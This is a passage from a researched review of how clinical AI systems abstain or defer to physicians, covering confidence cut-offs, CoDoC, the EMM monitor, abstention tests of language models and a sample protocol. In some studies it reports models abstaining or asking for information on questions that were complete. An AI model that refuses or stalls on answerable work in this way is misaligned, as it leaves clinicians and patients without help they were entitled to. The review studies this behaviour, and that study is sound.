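2. Choose a cut-off using past cases with known diagnoses, by checking how often the model was right above each possible cut-off.
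3. When a new patient scores above the cut-off, use the model's answer.
4. When a new patient scores below it, give no answer and pass the case to a physician.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 scans as cancer or no cancer and makes 115 errors, while physicians reading the same scans without its help make 80. The table shows what would happen at different cut-offs if physicians read every scan on which the model abstained.

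| Cut-off on confidence | Answer rate | Model's errors | Error rate among answered cases | Physicians' errors on the rest | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 115 | 11.5% | 0 | 115 |
| 70% | 90% | 75 | 8.3% | 20 | 95 |
| 85% | 70% | 30 | 4.3% | 44 | 74 |
| 95% | 50% | 10 | 2.0% | 60 | 70 |
| Model answers nothing | 0% | 0 | n/a | 80 | 80 |

Raising the cut-off to 95% reduces the error rate among answered cases from 11.5% to 2.0%, but the model then answers only half the scans. This error rate keeps falling as the model answers less, so a hospital can't use it to choose a cut-off, but it can use the total number of errors made by the model and the physicians. Among these options, the total is lowest, at 70, when the model and the physicians each take half the scans. Giving physicians all 1,000 scans would raise it to 80, because they make 20 errors on the 500 scans where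 the model is most confident, while the model makes 10.

The cut-off with the fewest total errors may not be the best choice. Moving the cut-off from 85% to 95% avoids four errors but gives physicians 200 extra readings, which a department with a backlog may be unable to handle. The total also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, so a hospital would have to weight the two, as in a net benefit calculation.

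The method also needs scores that differ between cases. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a small language model rated its confidence in 551 diagnoses from 0 to 1, and more than 60% of the cases received either 1.0 or 0.95. With a target of 98% accuracy among accepted diagnoses, the researchers could accept anywhere from 40% to 60% of cases, depending on the arbitrary order of the tied cases.

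### Counting the physician's errors as well

Developers often report only a model's error rate on the cases it answers, for each share of cases answered. Konuk, Welch and colleagues point out in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* that the ideal model by this measure would always abstain. They propose counting the errors of the model and the doctor together.

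One study tested dividing cases between a model and doctors, using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres in eight countries. The images had been assessed by 66 doctors, about 14 per patient. Dividing the cases gave better results than either the model or the doctors alone, both at familiar hospitals and at hospitals or on ultrasound machines not included in the training data. On images from unfamiliar machines, the F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) rose by about 4%, and doctors spent 75% less time than if they had read every case.

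At familiar hospitals, the best answer rate was 60% with one way of estimating uncertainty and 95% with another. At unfamiliar hospitals, doctors had to take a larger share of cases. Konuk and colleagues therefore warn that a cut-off chosen at one hospital may not suit another. They also report each method at its best answer rate, but a hospital would have to choose the rate before knowing the results. No method was clearly best, and the plain probability from an ordinary network was competitive with more complicated estimates.

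### Learning where the physician does better

A confidence cut-off does not account for the physician's abilities. A model may be 75% confident on two scans, one so blurred that a radiologist could only guess and the other showing a harmless scar that any radiologist would recognise. The cut-off would treat both scans the same, although only the second is worth deferring.

Learned deferral tries to identify which cases a system should hand to a physician. Developers train the system on past cases for which they have the true diagnosis, the model's answer and the physician's answer. They can add "defer" to the classifier's possible answers and train everything together, or leave the classifier unchanged and train a small second model, often called a router or rejector, to choose between the classifier and the physician. A separate router suits hospitals better because they usually can't alter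 a commercial product.

The router should defer a case when the model's chance of error exceeds the physician's by more than a penalty for the physician's time. In the invented table, the model misreads 10% of the 200 scans with confidence between 85% and 95%, and physicians misread 8%. Deferring these scans avoids an average of one error per 50 readings, so it is worthwhile only if the hospital would accept that trade. For scans with confidence above 95%, the model misreads 2% and physicians misread 4%, so deferring would make results worse even with no penalty for physicians' time.

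#### CoDoC

The best-known example in medicine is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which researchers at Google and DeepMind built as an add-on for existing diagnostic models. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described it in a preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in July 2023. For each past case, CoDoC uses the diagnostic model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, but it does not need the images.

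1. For each possible score, estimate how often the model and the clinicians were right, separately for patients with and without the disease. Few past cases have exactly the same score, so the method smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores.
2. Combine the figures for sick and healthy patients, using a weight that sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity.
3. Subtract the model's result from the clinicians' result. The difference is the advantage of deferring at that score.
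4. Defer every new case whose score falls where the advantage is positive.

The smoothing is there because positive cases are scarce. Earlier systems tried many cut-offs and kept those that worked best on past cases. With few cancers to learn from, many cut-offs do equally well on those cases, and nothing indicates which will do well on new ones.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The researchers replayed the readers' recorded decisions, using CoDoC's decision where it relied on the model and the readers' original decision where it deferred.

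| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

CoDoC reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. The headline result was 25% fewer false positives with no loss of detected cancers, but the reduction calculated from the specificities in the table is about 20%. Dvijotham and colleagues counted a loss of less than five percentage points as no worse than existing practice. This margin is generous when specificity is 96%, because a fall to 91% would more than double the number of healthy women called back.

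The team also tested CoDoC with five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from Bangladesh. With three of them, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15% without losing sensitivity. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved performance. Deferral helps only if the score helps identify cases where clinicians do better than the AI.

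All of these gains are simulated. DeepMind's announcement, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describes the clinical settings as hypothetical and the data as historic and de-identified. A November 2026 review, *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, still describes CoDoC by its original tests, and no prospective trial seems to have followed. Radiologists have since tried a related rule in mammography, and a later section describes the results. Replaying old cases assumes that readers would have made the same decisions if a machine had already removed the easy ones. The remaining cases would include a higher share of cancers and ambiguous images than a normal day's work, and readers might treat them differently.

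#### Tests with other radiologists' readings

Most other research on learned deferral simulates physicians, for instance by taking the correct answers and changing some at random. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) instead used a public set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. They pooled the radiologists into one average reader and compared accuracy on 14 findings, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs. The radiologists alone were right 91.9% of the time, the AI alone 92.0%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%.

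Learned deferral in its usual form reached 92.0% accuracy, no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues then gave the router a third option: to defer and also show the radiologist the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

The best routers did just as well when their only input was the name of the finding, without the image or the AI's answer. With only that input, a router must send every X-ray to the same kind of reader for a given finding, so its gain came from matching findings to the readers best at them rather than identifying uncertain cases. A hospital could do the same with a fixed list. The dataset was also small, and pooling the radiologists hid the differences between them.

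### What happens when the images change

A system that learns from one set of patients when to defer to a physician may fail on another. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages nerve fibres and can cause blindness. They compared two learned methods with five uncertainty measures: the network's own probability, disagreement within an ensemble of ten networks, and three techniques that generate ten variants of a single network. The learned methods treated deferral as an extra answer with an adjustable penalty and used no data on physicians' errors.

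If a method defers the right images, its accuracy on the remaining images should rise as it defers more. Accuracy rose at first for both learned methods, but it began to fall at a deferral rate of about 15% for one and about 40% for the other. Small changes in the cost setting caused large jumps in the share of images deferred. One method had also learned to defer mostly eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it could classify them correctly. Sending these patients to a doctor is reasonable in screening, but this behaviour has little to do with the method's uncertainty.

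With three of the uncertainty measures, including the network's own probability, performance improved steadily as the system deferred more cases. Performance worsened throughout with Monte Carlo dropout, one of the techniques that generate variants. Cut-offs were also hard to set, because most uncertainty scores clustered near zero and a slight change in the cut-off could make a system defer every case.

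The researchers then created a distribution shift by adding blur or random noise to the test images. Blur made little difference. With noise, one learned method deferred images that it would have classified correctly, so its accuracy fell each time the deferral rate rose. Only two of the five uncertainty measures still worked as intended.

Wundram and Baumgartner conclude that uncertainty measures are a promising alternative to learned deferral, and their results on artificially degraded images support this. They also tested photographs from a camera not used in training, but no model classified these well enough for a meaningful test of deferral. Uncertainty measures can identify the weak answers of a working model, but a hospital needs another way to detect that the model has stopped working. The study covered one disease and only two learned methods. It also measured accuracy only on the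 images that the models kept, so it cannot show how any of these methods would perform together with a physician.

### Checking a closed commercial model from outside

Many of these methods need access to the model's internal workings or at least to its confidence score. A hospital that buys a commercial product may get only the model's answer. In October 2025, researchers at Stanford University published a method for this situation, the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM). *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works with a commercial model that looks for bleeding in the brain on head CT scans.

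The researchers train five more models of different designs to do the same task as the commercial model, and all six analyze each new scan. The confidence score is the percentage of the five that give the same answer as the commercial model. The score does not change that answer. Cut-offs on the score determine whether the radiologist is advised to have more, about the same or less confidence in the answer than usual, and accordingly to proceed, take a closer look or seek a second opinion.

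The team tested EMM on more than 2,900 scans with one commercial product and one open-source model. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that more than half the scans fell into the increased-confidence category, and that in 4% of cases EMM failed to detect that the monitored model was wrong. These misses were mostly scans that are also hard for radiologists, such as those with very small bleeds.

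The value of a warning depends on the monitored model's answer and on how common bleeding is. When the model reported a bleed, warnings improved accuracy at every prevalence, with a relative gain of up to 38% and false alarms below 1%. When it reported no bleed, warnings helped at the prevalence typical of emergency departments, but among inpatients and outpatients, who have fewer bleeds, the extra work outweighed the benefit.

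Suppose a monitor flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 "no bleed" answers are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and about 48 right ones, so nearly half of its warnings are correct. If only 5 of the 1,000 are wrong, it flags 4 wrong answers and about 50 right ones, and a radiologist must recheck more than 13 scans to find one missed bleed. The same cut-off can therefore be sensible in an emergency department with the higher error rate and wasteful on a ward with the lower one.

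EMM also needs labelled scans to train its five models for each new task, although Fang and colleagues found that performance improved little when they used more than about a quarter of their training data. Their test weighed accuracy gains against false alarms on stored scans, so it did not show what radiologists would do with the advice.

### Language models that ought to abstain

Language models that answer medical questions could in principle reply that they don't know. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers took 1,007 questions from American medical licensing exams and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical training, and had GPT-4.1 mini remove the most important fact from each. They compared models on the complete and incomplete questions, with and without an extra option to abstain.

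The study covered open models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, most of them small, and four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning improved abstention much. Human annotators checked a sample of the Qwen models' answers and judged that a clinician would have abstained or asked for more information on 38 of 49 incomplete questions. The models abstained on 5 of those 38, and unnecessarily on 2 others.

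High abstention rates weren't reassuring either. With one form of prompt, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 66% of the incomplete AMBOSS questions and 56% of the complete ones, so missing information only modestly affected its behaviour.

The test probably made models look worse than they are. The prompt stated that one option was correct and asked the model to "make your best effort and select the correct answer", which discourages abstaining. GPT-4.1 still got 67% of the incomplete AMBOSS questions right, compared with 82% of the complete ones, so removing a fact didn't always make a question unanswerable. The reported abstention rate was also exactly zero for all four OpenAI models, even on questions with no abstain option, which may reflect how the researchers processed the answers. The finding that Qwen models missed most of the cases that called for abstention is more reliable because it rests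 on the human check, though the sample was small and the models were older.

Machcha and colleagues also report that adding an abstain option raised the models' uncertainty more than removing the key fact did. They measured uncertainty by the number of options in a conformal prediction set, which can be larger when a question has one more option. For GPT-4.1 nano, the average set grew by exactly one in some tests, which seems to reflect the added option more than greater uncertainty.

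### Asking for more information is different from deferring

When a model abstains, it may lack a fact that the patient could supply in a minute, or the case may need a specialist. These situations call for different actions, but an abstain option doesn't distinguish between them. As the earlier blood test example showed, more information is worth getting only if it could change the decision, so a system should ideally identify what to ask as well as when to ask.

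In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, published in October 2026, Yang and Wu gave models three separate choices: diagnose the patient, ask for one more piece of information, or defer to a clinician. After asking, a model had to either diagnose or defer. The test used 50 synthetic patients from a public dataset. Each model saw 25%, 50%, 75% and all of each patient's information, which made 200 situations, and was not told how much was missing.

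The three models were Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra. They did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the facts, and in 50% of cases even when it had all of them. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the facts. GPT deferred more often than Gemini, but the comparison is imperfect because the researchers switched off GPT's reasoning and left the other two models on their default settings.

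Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions. In 105 situations, they compared the piece of information it chose with one chosen at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases after its own question and in 57% after the random one. The diagnosis was correct in 44% and 38% of all cases respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. About two-thirds of the diagnoses it gave were correct either way. Choosing its own information seems to have made Qwen more willing to give a diagnosis, but not clearly more accurate.

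Letting Qwen ask or defer, instead of only diagnose or abstain, did not make it safer overall. With only the two options, it gave 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses and abstained 63 times. With the new options, it avoided 14 of the 32 errors but lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses, and it made enough new errors elsewhere that the overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed. The error rate was 14 percentage points lower when a case had all its facts present. The dataset contains the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right action, so this test cannot show how often deferring was correct.

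### Sending the doubtful cases to a reviewer

Other researchers leave the language model's answer unchanged and use a separate uncertainty score to choose which answers a physician should check. Qiu and colleagues tested this approach in a study published in November 2026. Their main model, Qwen3.5-4B, is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. It questioned simulated patients, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis. The system then hid the diagnosis and reasoning and had the same model rate, on a five-level scale, whether the collected evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis.

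The system accepted the half of cases with the highest ratings and left the rest for review. Results depended heavily on the type of case:

| Cases | Model | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on the accepted half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 551 with common acute illnesses | Qwen3.5-4B | 84% | 98.9% |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | Qwen3.5-4B | 81% | 96.7% |
| 274 from many specialties | Qwen3.5-4B | 48% | 55% |
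| 274 from many specialties | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73% | 86% |

In the first set, 85 of the 88 wrong diagnoses were in the half left for review. Running the whole consultation five times and accepting only consistent answers raised accuracy on abdominal pain to 99.0%, but took five times as much computation. Repetition didn't help where the model lacked the knowledge. In the cases from many specialties, the small model got 31 patients wrong in all five attempts, and for 23 of them it gave a different wrong diagnosis each time.

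The study also proposes that a hospital test the system before accepting any of its answers without review. The hospital runs the system on its own past cases and calculates a lower confidence limit for accuracy in the accepted half. If the limit is at least 95%, the system may accept such cases after a single consultation. If it is lower, the hospital repeats the test with five consultations per case. If that also fails, clinicians review every case. With 150 accepted past cases, the 95% requirement allows at most three wrong diagnoses. In 200 simulations on the abdominal pain cases, a single consultation failed the test 165 times, and five consultations then passed in 164 of those. On the multi-specialty cases, neither version ever passed, even with the requirement relaxed to 90%, so every case went to clinicians. All the data were past or benchmark cases, and one of the two lead authors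 works for Mindray, a medical device maker.

A similar approach could help where specialists are scarce. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to recommend drugs for children with epilepsy at two groups of clinics in Uganda. The system learned from the prescriptions of 50 patients by writing successive versions of its own instructions, and it was more confident when different versions led to the same drugs. Its first choice matched the physician's prescription in 70% of cases in one group and 75% in the other. Agreement was 95% for the most confident half of cases and 99% for the most confident quarter. These figures measure agreement with local physicians, not whether the drugs controlled seizures.

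Researchers have used the same idea to sort hospital records for studies. *Confidence-linked and uncertainty-based staged framework for phenotype validation using large language models* describes a system that reads the imaging reports of stroke patients at 24 Korean hospitals. Language models make two attempts at each case, and a person reviews the records of any case that remains uncertain. The first attempt settled 507 of 1,072 test cases.

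Randomised trials should test whether such sorting saves physicians time without harming accuracy. One registered trial is designed to test this for a system called SCOUT in coronary heart disease. According to the registration, as reproduced on the website Syfrah, SCOUT uses three signals to find unreliable diagnoses from a language model: disagreement between different models, inconsistency when one model repeats the task, and a critique of the model's reasoning. Physicians will review AI diagnoses both with SCOUT and in the standard way, in random order. The trial will mainly measure whether they need less time with SCOUT while identifying the type of heart disease about as accurately. The registration contains no results.

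### How an average gain can hide worse results for some patients

Abstaining can reduce the overall error rate and still leave one group of patients worse off. Suppose that a model serves 800 patients from group A and 200 from group B, and that the hospital applies the same cut-off to all of them:

| Group | Errors if the model answers everyone | Answered above the cut-off | Errors among those answered |
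|---|---|---|---|
| A (800 patients) | 80 (10%) | 600 | 18 (3%) |
| B (200 patients) | 40 (20%) | 100 | 22 (22%) |
| All (1,000 patients) | 120 (12%) | 700 | 40 (5.7%) |

The overall error rate falls from 12% to 5.7%, but it rises from 20% to 22% for the group B patients who get an answer. This can happen when the model was trained on few patients like those in group B and gives wrong answers about them with high confidence. Half of group B also has to wait for a physician, compared with a quarter of group A.

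In the liver cancer data from Qiu and colleagues, the model's accuracy on the cases it accepted depended on the mix of patients. Among 181 patients at their hospital, its diagnosis was right for 98.9% of the accepted half. All the accepted patients had hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common type of liver cancer. Every patient with the rarer cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver went to a clinician, so the 98.9% does not measure the model's accuracy on that cancer. When the researchers added patients to make a group of 514 with a larger share of the rarer cancer, accuracy in the accepted half fell to 88.3%. In simulated mixtures, accuracy fell steadily as that share rose.

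There is less evidence on differences by sex, age or ethnic group. Fang and colleagues found that EMM's performance varied with gender, age and race, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data. Their summary doesn't give the size of the differences, and it covers how well the monitor worked, not how error rates changed once a model began to abstain. The conformal prediction sets for skin images described earlier met their target overall but missed it for melanoma, which suggests the same problem with rare diseases.

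A hospital can check for the problem by calculating the answer rate and error rate for each group, but the estimates are imprecise for small groups. With 22 errors among 100 answered patients from group B, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%, so the hospital could not tell whether abstaining had helped or hurt them.

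## What should a protocol tell the physician to do when the model is unsure?

A physician who receives a deferred case needs to know what the model is unsure about and why, what to do next and by when, and who is responsible. A confidence score provides very little of this, so a hospital has to settle the rest beforehand in a written protocol.

### What clinicians ask for

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test of a prototype that forecast staff absences and showed how uncertain each forecast was. Even when participants broadly understood the display, they asked what they should do with it. Nine wanted explanations, such as why the system had picked a particular date. One participant would use the information to arrange spare staff for days with high uncertainty, but that idea came from planning experience, not from the display.

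Clinicians describe similar needs. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts. Most wanted to be able to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. As an example of what can happen otherwise, the article cites a study that used INFLUENCE, a tool for estimating the risk that breast cancer will return after curative treatment, to guide the choice of first treatment. The recommendations were inadequate. The participants also wanted specific warnings inside the software they already use, with further detail available on request. All eight clinicians worked in specialist centres, and the interviews did not test whether meeting these needs would improve clinicians' decisions.

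An explanation is most useful when the physician can check it. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *From data to decision*, propose using wearable sensors to detect heart damage from chemotherapy. Their example of a good alert lists the changes behind it, such as a resting heart rate nine beats a minute above the patient's usual level and 30% fewer steps. In their scheme, a moderate risk leads to questions about symptoms and a blood test, and a high risk leads to an urgent heart ultrasound or a specialist consultation. They add that the hospital must specify which team is responsible, what it records and how quickly it acts. They present the scheme as a concept that still needs prospective testing.

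Responsibility is the easiest part of a protocol for hospitals to leave vague. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe about AI that prescribes drugs without a physician reviewing each decision. Asked to imagine a bad outcome, respondents placed more responsibility on organisations, such as the AI company and the health system, than on individuals. They accepted more responsibility themselves when the system had passed the case to a clinician for review. Deferring a case therefore shifts some of the responsibility to the reviewer along with the work, so the reviewer needs enough time and information to make a real decision.

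### Matching the cause to the action

The right response depends on why the model is unsure:

| Cause | How staff can recognise it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| An input is missing or wrong | A blank or implausible entry in the record | Get the input and run the model again |
| The patient is unlike those in the training data | Age, illness or measurements outside the range the developers used | Set the model aside and decide without it |
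| The risk is near the treatment threshold | The range around the estimate includes the threshold | Do a further test or ask a senior clinician, if either could change the decision |
| Similar patients have different outcomes | Complete inputs, a typical patient, and no further test that would help | Observe, fix a time for review, and decide with the patient |

Staff should work down the table in order, because a patient may fit several rows. A missing result may explain why a patient looks unusual, and comparing a risk with the threshold makes sense only if the model's estimate is credible. Staff can check most of these causes directly, which matters because statistical estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate, as the first section explained.

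A model may be unsure because an input is missing. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) describes an invented 65-year-old with diabetes and kidney disease who arrives at hospital mildly confused. The system calculates a high probability of raised blood sugar but gives no recommendation, because nobody has transferred the readings from the patient's glucose monitor and a standard blood panel is missing. It requests both by name. If staff can't get an input before a decision is due, they should treat the model as unavailable for that patient. Letting the software fill in a typical value would hide the fact that the input is missing.

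*Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional system that gives a 78-year-old a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs and adds that its training patients were mostly younger. The physician has no good way to adjust the 72%. LaRocco and colleagues argue that when a patient is unlike those the model was trained on, the screen should show no recommendation, because automation bias could lead a physician to follow one that has no sound basis.

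Their respondents agreed less on this. When the evidence didn't favour one treatment, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options. When the model had seen too few similar patients, 47% wanted no recommendation, a clear shift but not a majority. The survey went out through email lists and used written scenarios, so it measures the stated preferences of those who chose to reply.

Clinicians may still want to see why a patient counts as unfamiliar. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (2025), a paper on dementia care, suggests showing the past case the system is basing its judgement on, so that the clinician can see how the current patient differs. It also warns that frequent flags could make clinicians doubt sound judgements or cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts.

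**Risk near the threshold.** Asking a colleague, like ordering a test, is worthwhile only if it could change the treatment. A senior clinician who sees the same numbers and has no more experience of the illness adds little and delays the decision.

Treatment can sometimes serve as a diagnostic test. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians decided whether to give patients fluids or drugs that raise blood pressure. When unsure, they often chose a small amount of fluid and watched what happened. One explained that "response to treatment is diagnostic information." A protocol can allow for this by specifying the small first dose and when to check its effect.

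**Irreducible doubt.** Once staff have ruled out the other causes, more testing only delays the decision. If the illness progresses slowly and the patient can return quickly, the physician can observe the patient. Otherwise, the physician must choose a treatment despite the doubt. The patient's view of the possible harms matters most here, because the medical evidence doesn't settle the choice.

Patient groups consulted by Riley and colleagues generally wanted to hear how uncertain their own prediction was, to help them choose between options. How the physician explains this uncertainty also matters. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* reports a randomised trial in patients having surgery. One group heard that information from AI may be general or uncertain and that named professionals remain responsible for interpreting it, while the other had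 a general supportive conversation. Patients in the first group felt much less uncertain about the AI and trusted the clinical team more. The difference was about 2.5 standard deviations, which is extremely large for the effect of a conversation, perhaps partly because the questions closely matched what the staff had just explained.

Patients also want to know that a person is in charge. Colliver, Parisini and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, surveyed 475 people in Britain, most of them current or former cancer patients. Asked what would make AI more acceptable, 84% chose the continued involvement of health professionals, and 61% chose a clear explanation of how the AI works.

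### A sample protocol

Suspected antibiotic resistance is a good test for a protocol because the physician must act before knowing which drug will work. The laboratory usually takes about two days to grow a culture of the bacteria and test drugs on it.

The hospital, the model and all the numbers below are invented. A real hospital's infection specialists would have to set the drugs and time limits for their own patients. The model estimates the probability that the bacteria resist ceftriaxone, the ward's usual antibiotic. The alternative, meropenem, works against most of these resistant bacteria, but hospitals reserve it because heavy use encourages resistance to it. The hospital judges that giving ceftriaxone for a resistant infection is nine times as bad as giving meropenem needlessly, so it sets the treatment threshold for meropenem at a 10% probability of resistance. Across the hospital,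 15% of such infections are resistant.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Patients covered | Adults on general wards with a suspected serious urinary infection and stable blood pressure. Patients with signs of shock get meropenem immediately, whatever the model's output. Patients with a severe allergy to either drug are outside the protocol, and the physician calls the infection specialist. |
| Trigger | **A:** earlier culture results are missing. **B:** the patient belongs to a group absent from the training data, such as transplant recipients. **C:** the range around the estimated risk includes 10%. |
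| What the alert shows | The trigger, the action, the deadline and the name of the person responsible. The estimated risk appears only for C. |
| Person notified | The prescribing physician, immediately. For B and C, also the infection specialist on call. |
| Time limits | The prescriber acknowledges the alert within 15 minutes. After that it goes to the senior physician on duty, and after 30 minutes the nurse in charge calls the hospital's emergency team. The patient gets the first antibiotic dose within 60 minutes of the alert. |
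| Action | **A:** find the earlier results and run the model again. **B:** the specialist chooses the drug without the model. **C:** the specialist reviews the patient's history and orders a rapid resistance test if the result can arrive in time. |
| Treatment meanwhile | Staff take blood and urine for culture, give fluids if needed and check vital signs every 15 minutes. If the patient gets worse, the physician gives meropenem at once. |
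| Default if the specialist has not replied, or the results have not arrived, at 60 minutes | **A and B:** the prescriber gives meropenem. **C:** the prescriber gives meropenem if the estimate is 10% or more, and ceftriaxone if it is lower. |
| Overriding | The prescriber may choose either drug at any time and writes one sentence explaining why. Giving ceftriaxone against the specialist's advice also requires a call to the senior physician. |
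| Record | Model version, inputs, output, trigger, times of alert and response, names, drug given, reason for any override, and the culture result. |
| Review | When the culture result arrives, the physician changes to the narrowest drug that works. |

The defaults differ because a missing estimate and a borderline one are different problems. With triggers A and B, the physician has no credible estimate for the patient, so the best figure to use is the hospital's resistance rate of 15%. If an unneeded course of meropenem counts as 1 unit of harm and ceftriaxone for a resistant infection counts as 9, the expected harm is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 with ceftriaxone and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 with meropenem. In a hospital where only 5% of these infections were resistant, the figures would be 0.45 and 0.95, and the default should be ceftriaxone.

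With trigger C, the estimate is credible but close to the threshold, so the default is to follow the estimate rather than the top of its range (see the section on treatment decisions).

Suppose the model raises a trigger A alert at 14:00 for a woman with a kidney infection, because her earlier cultures were done at another hospital. Her physician acknowledges the alert at 14:10 and phones the other laboratory, which reports that she carried resistant bacteria four months ago. The model now gives a risk of 34%, and she gets meropenem at 14:35. If the laboratory had not answered, she would have got the same drug by 15:00. If her culture shows two days later that ceftriaxone would work, her physician switches her to it.

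A hospital should also check that the triggers fire when they should. Monnerat, in *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?*, recommends testing whether a system detects missing data, conflicting evidence, questions outside its scope and low confidence. The hospital would then define who reviews the flagged outputs and how quickly. For the sample protocol, staff could delete the culture history from 50 old records and count how many trigger an alert.

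### How many cases can the staff review?

A protocol works only if the people named in it have time to respond. If a model handles 200 patients a day and defers 15% of them, clinicians have 30 cases to review, which takes 10 hours at 20 minutes each. If it defers 10%, they have 20 cases, which take 6 hours and 40 minutes.

One clinician with eight hours can review 24 cases, or 12% of the patients. At a deferral rate of 15%, six cases are left over every day, and after four days the backlog is a full day's work. A rate of 12% isn't safe either, because the number of deferred cases varies from day to day. If each patient independently has a 12% chance of deferral, more than 24 cases will be deferred on nearly half of all days. Lowering the rate to about 9% reduces that to about one day in 17.

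Time limits make the requirement stricter. At 9%, the clinician gets an average of 18 cases in eight hours, or just over two an hour, and can review three an hour. But if the cases arrive at random, four or more will arrive in about one hour out of five. Four reviews take 80 minutes, so at least one patient would miss a 60-minute deadline. A hospital that promises a quick response needs a second reviewer for busy hours or a default that is acceptable to use fairly often.

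A lower deferral rate can also let more errors through. If the rate falls from 15% to 10%, ten more patients a day get the model's answer without review. Suppose the model is wrong about 12% of these patients and a clinician would be wrong about 4%. Reviewing them would prevent 0.8 errors a day and take 3 hours and 20 minutes, or about four hours of work per error prevented. The hospital can compare this with what the same clinician could do elsewhere. If the errors are serious, it should hire more reviewers before it chooses to defer fewer patients.

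If a hospital sets the cut-off before finding staff to review the deferred cases, the reviews will probably be slow or superficial, and the hospital won't be able to tell from its deferral rate. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output. Review can even make results worse. According to an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, when AI alone is consistently better than clinicians alone, it also tends to do better than the two together, so human correction is likely to add errors. The essay is an opinion piece about a trend, and a model that is better on average can still be worse on unfamiliar patients. Still, it is a good reason to measure how clinicians perform on deferred cases instead of assuming they will be right.

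The choice of model affects the workload too. Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a method called SA-ROC, which separates the model scores clinicians can rely on from a "Gray Zone" in which a person must decide. When its developers applied it to two cancer-screening models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the model with the better performance figures was less safe under the strictest safety requirements. A hospital choosing between products should therefore ask how many of its own patients would fall in the Gray Zone at the level of safety it requires.

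### How the published frameworks compare

Several groups have published general schemes for turning uncertainty into action. CURE-AI, published in November 2026, is the most explicit. It consists of five rules:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is high and inputs are missing, ask for the missing inputs.
2. If aleatoric uncertainty is high, the inputs are complete and the model's explanation is stable, accept the uncertainty and advise against further tests.
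3. If uncertainty multiplied by the severity of the possible harm exceeds a safety limit, defer to a clinician.
4. If the model's output conflicts with a mandatory hospital protocol, withhold the output, or alert a supervisor when the risk is high.
5. If a prognosis is uncertain because the record covers too short a period, wait and measure again.

Zikos and colleagues show that 20% uncertainty may be acceptable in low-risk triage but should lead to deferral in cancer surgery. If the uncertainty comes from one missing blood test, the system should request that test. Each hospital unit sets its own limits on uncertainty, which may also depend on the user, so a specialist can have a wider limit than a trainee. The hospital's governance board is responsible for keeping the rules up to date.

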